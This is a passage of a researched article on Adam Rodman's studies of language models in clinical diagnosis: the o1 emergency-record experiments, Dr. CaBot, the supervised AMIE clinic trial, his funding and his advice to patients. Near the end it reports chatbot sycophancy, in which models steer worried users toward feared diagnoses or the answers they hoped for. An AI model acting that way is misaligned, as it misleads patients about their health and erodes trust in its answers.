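Everett and colleagues also found that GPT-4 anchored on the physician's answers, although they had told it to analyze each case before considering those answers to prevent this. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's original diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first. When GPT-4 went first, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time.

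Rodman's more recent work raises doubts about the test cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, with Rodman as joint senior author, trained a model called PrecepTron to grade answers as physicians do. It reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including the *JAMA* study and the first two trials in the table. PrecepTron learned from physicians' scores in these studies, so this result shows that the scoring was consistent, but not that the scores measured the right thing.

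They then gave GPT-5 each case a few words at a time. GPT-5 listed ten possible diagnoses after seeing roughly the first 40 words of a CPC, which typically runs to more than 1,000. The list included the right diagnosis in 42% of cases, and its first choice was right in 12%. These CPCs were too recent to have been in its training data. It also earned at least 80% of the points on four of five questions from the management cases after seeing a similarly short extract. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the scoring may reward good guesses. A high score on such cases is therefore weaker evidence of clinical reasoning than it seemed in 2023.

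### Collaborators and ARISE

Kanjee, a hospitalist at BIDMC, has worked on nearly all of these studies, grading in the first and later helping to write the management cases. Crowe, the other grader in 2023, had moved to Stanford's hospital medicine division by 2026. Like Rodman, both could judge answers as practicing internists.

The Stanford partners added technical and organizational experience. According to the ARiSE Healthcare Network, Jonathan Chen, a physician with a doctorate, turned his graduate work in computer science into an AI system for students and now leads a research group in clinical informatics. Ethan Goh practiced internal medicine and founded a startup before running studies of language models across several hospitals. In a June 2024 interview, summarized in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *AI and the Evolution of Medical Thought with Dr. Adam Rodman* (2024), Rodman emphasized that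 medicine needs this kind of collaboration between computer scientists and doctors.

Rodman and Chen founded ARISE (AI Research and Science Evaluation), according to the Massachusetts Medical Society. The network is meant to run trials at several centers that compare AI alone, doctors alone and doctors with AI. It dates from 2024, after the first trial had finished recruiting, so the partnership behind it already existed. Goh is its executive director, and it has site leaders at the universities of Virginia and Minnesota.

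ARISE now also reviews other people's research. In January 2026 it published its first annual report on clinical AI, which Rodman led with Chen, Goh and Peter Brodeur. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary by a Stanford science writer who contributed to the report, highlights a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used data from real patients.

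### Hopes and fears in 2024

In the short term, Rodman hoped for an AI second-opinion service that a doctor could order through the electronic health record, much like a consultation with a colleague. He thought the technology already existed, but that research had not yet shown when in the diagnostic process an opinion would help most, which patients would benefit, or how to monitor the answers for safety. Anyone who claimed otherwise, he wrote, "has something to sell." The anchoring that Everett and colleagues found a year later is another practical difficulty, because a second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first.

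He had already tried an informal version. A pregnant patient was in the hospital with severe abdominal pain that specialists couldn't explain, and her pregnancy ruled out many advanced tests. With her agreement, and without entering information that could identify her, Rodman opened ChatGPT and discussed its suggestions with her. His original hypothesis, which ChatGPT's answers supported, turned out to be right. He remembered that the conversation had made them both more confident and more involved. But a wrong answer, stated confidently, might have reassured them just as much.

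He imagined that hundreds or thousands of AI agents would eventually read doctors' notes, listen to their visits with patients and prompt them to ask better questions. He hoped this would free doctors from data entry and give them more time for people.

Rodman expected better methods to reduce hallucinations but saw no reason to think anyone would ever eliminate them. He took seriously the studies showing that models had absorbed racial, ethnic and gender biases from their training data, and he acknowledged that researchers he respected thought he was deluding himself about the models' abilities. He was pessimistic about how some health systems were introducing these tools, and he did not expect the models to solve the problem of cost or vulnerable people's lack of access to care.

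## Studies of hospital records and patients, and present roles, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, Rodman said that researchers still needed to test language models on unedited hospital records and on real patients. He and his colleagues published a study of each in spring 2026.

### Emergency room records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which *Science* published on April 30. One experiment used records from BIDMC's emergency room. Rodman shared the senior authorship with Jonathan Chen and with Arjun Manrai, who works on biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. The team had posted a first version in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The published title omits "superhuman", but the team still claims in the abstract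 that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment.

For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected 80 patients whom the hospital had admitted from the emergency room to a general ward or intensive care during a two-week period. The published analysis covers 76 patients. The researchers copied the text in each record when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. Two internists and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, each used the same text to list up to five possible diagnoses.

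Rodman and Kanjee separately read every patient's full record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. To disguise the lists, the team put them in one format and used a language model to spell out abbreviations. The graders also had to guess the source of each list. One answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

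| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

*Share of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.*

o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two on admission. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. The grading was also somewhat subjective, since Rodman and Kanjee initially gave the same score just 54% of the time.

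The unedited records contained many judgments by other clinicians. According to the preprint, the triage text included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the admission text included the admitting team's assessment and plan. The two internists saw the same text, so the comparison was fair, but the experiment doesn't show how well o1 would have done if it had started with the patient rather than the records. It also left out everyone the emergency room sent home, and much of the point of triage is to tell those people apart from the seriously ill.

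Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency physicians mostly decide how urgently patients need care, where they should go next and what to do immediately, and a list of diagnoses is only part of that. The model and the internists worked from text alone, so they could not see or hear how distressed a patient was. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the paper excellent in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but he objected to the press release, which claimed that the model had beaten doctors in emergency room decisions. The doctors in the study gave second opinions on paper, and neither they nor the model decided anything about a patient's care.

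### The other five experiments

The other experiments tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on written cases, including those from the *JAMA* study and the GPT-4 trials. On 143 CPCs, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time. The model did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of the result.

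Its largest lead was on the five management cases, where its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter allenlimd wrote in response to the paper, argues that this 55-point gap doesn't clearly show that the model is better than physicians. That seems right, because the scoring favors longer answers, as it did in the GPT-4 management trial.

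Elsewhere the results were closer than the abstract implies. On the vignettes from the first GPT-4 trial, median scores were 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians without AI, but the adjusted difference of 20 points was not quite significant (95% confidence interval, −0.4 to 41). o1-preview was also not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. The "hundreds of physicians" in the abstract come mostly from an older survey of 553 clinicians, who estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. On this task, o1-preview did only slightly better than GPT-4, while the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's.

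*Science* printed a commentary by Hopkins and Cornelisse alongside the paper. In a passage that allenlimd quotes, they write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor" and that authentic clinical work is a much harder test. Rodman and his coauthors largely agree. They conclude that language models have now surpassed most of the tests in the tradition that Ledley and Lusted began in 1959, and they see an urgent need for trials in which doctors use the models to care for patients.

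OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, nearly 17 months before the paper was published. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, so the figures probably understate what a doctor could get from a current one. Using a better model would not remove the limits of the study's design, however.

### A machine that presents cases

Manrai and Rodman have also worked on a system that argues for a diagnosis as an expert at a CPC would. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) named it Dr. CaBot, after Richard Cabot, in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. It uses a general model, originally OpenAI's o3. For each new case, it retrieves two similar CPCs as examples of style and makes up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts from leading journals. It then writes a discussion with citations and turns it into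 slides, with narration that includes "uh" and "um" at the team's instruction.

In 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published CaBot's diagnosis in one of its CPCs, the first by an AI in the series. The case's first author was Gurpreet Dhaliwal, the diagnostician who introduced Rodman's lecture in 2022.

Five internists read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 26% of 62 judgments. Guessing would usually be right about half the time, so the internists seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they couldn't tell the two apart. One internist complained of "AI speech patterns" in a text by a physician. The internists also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality, reasoning, citations and how engaging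 they were.

A 2026 revision of the paper added a harder test, using GPT-5.4. The team gave CaBot referral letters for 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. According to the abstract, CaBot identified the working diagnosis in 69% of cases, but the detailed results show that this figure is for the broad category of disease. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 64%. Specialists had confirmed a diagnosis in only 26 of the 72 cases, and CaBot named half of those. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a set of 26 letters that did not, CaBot named it in eight (31%).

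### AMIE at a BIDMC clinic

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is Google's research system for medical conversations with patients. Google had previously tested it with actors playing patients. Between April and November 2025, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it with real patients at Healthcare Associates, BIDMC's primary care practice, and reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Rodman was the last author and one of the study's leaders.

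The patients had booked an urgent care visit for a single new problem that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted by text with AMIE. It adapted its questions to the diagnoses it was considering, then checked its summary with the patient and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

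An internist watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE seriously upset the patient or if the patient asked to stop. Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished, and none of those conversations needed a safety stop. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to ask more questions to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

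The result is encouraging for a first study, but the study was small. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be around 3%, which would matter a great deal in a practice with 40,000 patients. The study also couldn't test whether AMIE would send a seriously ill patient to the emergency room, because none of the participants needed to go.

Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, so the researchers analyzed 98. Eight weeks after each visit, Rodman and two colleagues read the patient's chart, without seeing AMIE's answers, and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 88 cases (90%) and was first on the list in 55 (56%).

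In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the study compared AMIE's suggestions with a clinician's judgment. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient. If AMIE influenced a diagnosis, the study would have counted AMIE as correct for agreeing with it. This can't explain the whole result, because accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

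A panel of internists also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians, who included residents and nurse practitioners as well as fully trained physicians. The panel, which didn't know which were which, found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but it rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could use the medical record, a physical examination and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think having less information led AMIE to consider more diagnoses and suggest more tests.

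Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits. For 16 of them, they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript, and they found it helpful in three-quarters of the other 44. In interviews, they compared it to the work of a third-year medical student. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment. Even so, fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest or would keep their information confidential.

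The study had a single arm, so every participant used AMIE and nobody had an ordinary visit for comparison. It therefore can't show whether AMIE made visits more efficient, diagnoses more accurate or patients healthier. It also can't show that AMIE caused the change in attitudes, because each patient also talked to a supervising physician after the chat and received $25 to $50. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's account of the work, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept that the study doesn't support any figure for how well AMIE works compared with usual care.

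Rodman's biography for a Massachusetts Medical Society event in May 2026 is less careful. It credits him with leading several randomized controlled trials, including "the first pre-registered clinical trial of a patient-facing ...". He has helped to lead randomized trials, such as those of doctors using GPT-4. The quoted words, however, seem to refer to the AMIE study, which was pre-registered but had no control group. The researchers randomized only how they presented the plans to the panel. Brodeur and colleagues also make a narrower claim to be first, covering only language-model chatbots that conduct text-based urgent care visits under live supervision. They cite earlier studies of other chatbots with real patients.

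### Posts, funding and interests

In May 2026, according to the same biography, Rodman was director of AI programs at BIDMC's Carl J. Shapiro Institute for Research and Education. He also led the steering group for bringing AI into the medical school's curriculum and was an associate editor of the journal *NEJM AI*. His Leverett House biography lists the same posts, but neither biography gives starting dates.

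Both also describe him as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and so does the *Science* paper. The Massachusetts Medical Society adds that he works there on oversight systems for AI that deals directly with patients. The AMIE paper lists his affiliations as BIDMC and Google Research, a separate division. It also says he was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period, so he must have held the post at some point between April and November 2025. He may have moved between divisions, or the labels may just be imprecise, since both divisions worked on AMIE.

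His funders in 2026 were the National Institutes of Health, the federal health research agency ARPA-H, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the Macy Foundation and Google Research. The Moore and Macy foundations supported his part of the *Science* paper, and his only declared interest in it was his Google post. The paper tested models from OpenAI, a Google competitor, so the post gave him no obvious reason to favor them.

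Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the AMIE study, and Rodman had a post at Google while helping to lead the study at the hospital. He also helped set the final diagnoses and was one of two physicians who judged whether AMIE's lists matched them. None of this shows that he was biased, and he was not on the panel that compared AMIE with the clinicians. But the 90% figure would be more convincing if people with no connection to Google had done the grading.

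### Advice to patients and doctors

Most of Rodman's recent public statements have been about patients who ask chatbots for medical advice. He discussed this on the Boston public radio station GBH on November 9, 2026 (Bedford and Lopez, *Harvard physician shares how to talk to AI about your health*, 2026). A year earlier, the Advisory Board (2025), a health care research firm, reported his view that chatbots can help patients prepare for appointments.

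He gave his most detailed advice in the Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), published in May, where he sorted questions like a traffic light:

- **Green:** general questions that depend little on the patient's circumstances, such as how to plan meals for diabetes or what side effects a drug has.
- **Yellow:** questions to ask with a doctor involved, such as what a test result means or how to prepare for a visit.
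- **Red:** how to manage a condition, or whether the doctor has prescribed the right drug.

The red category is consistent with o1-preview's 89% score on management cases in Rodman's paper, because physicians wrote those cases and included the details that mattered. Patients often don't know which details to give. Rodman cites a study led by Andrew Bean, in which models identified conditions well on their own but much less well in conversation with real people. Scientific American reported that participants using the models reached the right conclusion only about a third of the time.

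Rodman's remedy is to describe the problem to the chatbot in a line or two and ask it to interview you as a doctor would. He suggested this in WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*, a 2026 radio interview about an essay he wrote for the *New York Times*, and said you could then ask the chatbot for the three most important things to tell your doctor and the three best questions to ask. His approach resembles what AMIE did at the clinic, but without a physician watching. He discourages people from using AI to decide how urgent an emergency is, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

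He also warned WNYC's listeners about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please the user. If a person sounds worried about a headache, a chatbot can steer the conversation towards brain cancer. Someone who wants a second opinion because they can't accept a diagnosis may get the answer they hoped for.

He tells patients to remove their names and other identifying details first, as he does himself, but concedes that someone could probably still identify them. He is uneasy about companies that draw information directly from medical records, even with permission. Asked which company's chatbot he recommended, he declined to choose and praised the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The host had introduced him with his hospital and Harvard posts but had not mentioned Google.

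Rodman told WNYC that probably all of his residents use AI tools such as OpenEvidence. He wants doctors to check complex answers, because the tools can still misrepresent a paper. He worries more that doctors in training may never learn to recognize a bad answer. He hopes for what he calls "triadic care", in which AI becomes part of the relationship between patients and their doctors.
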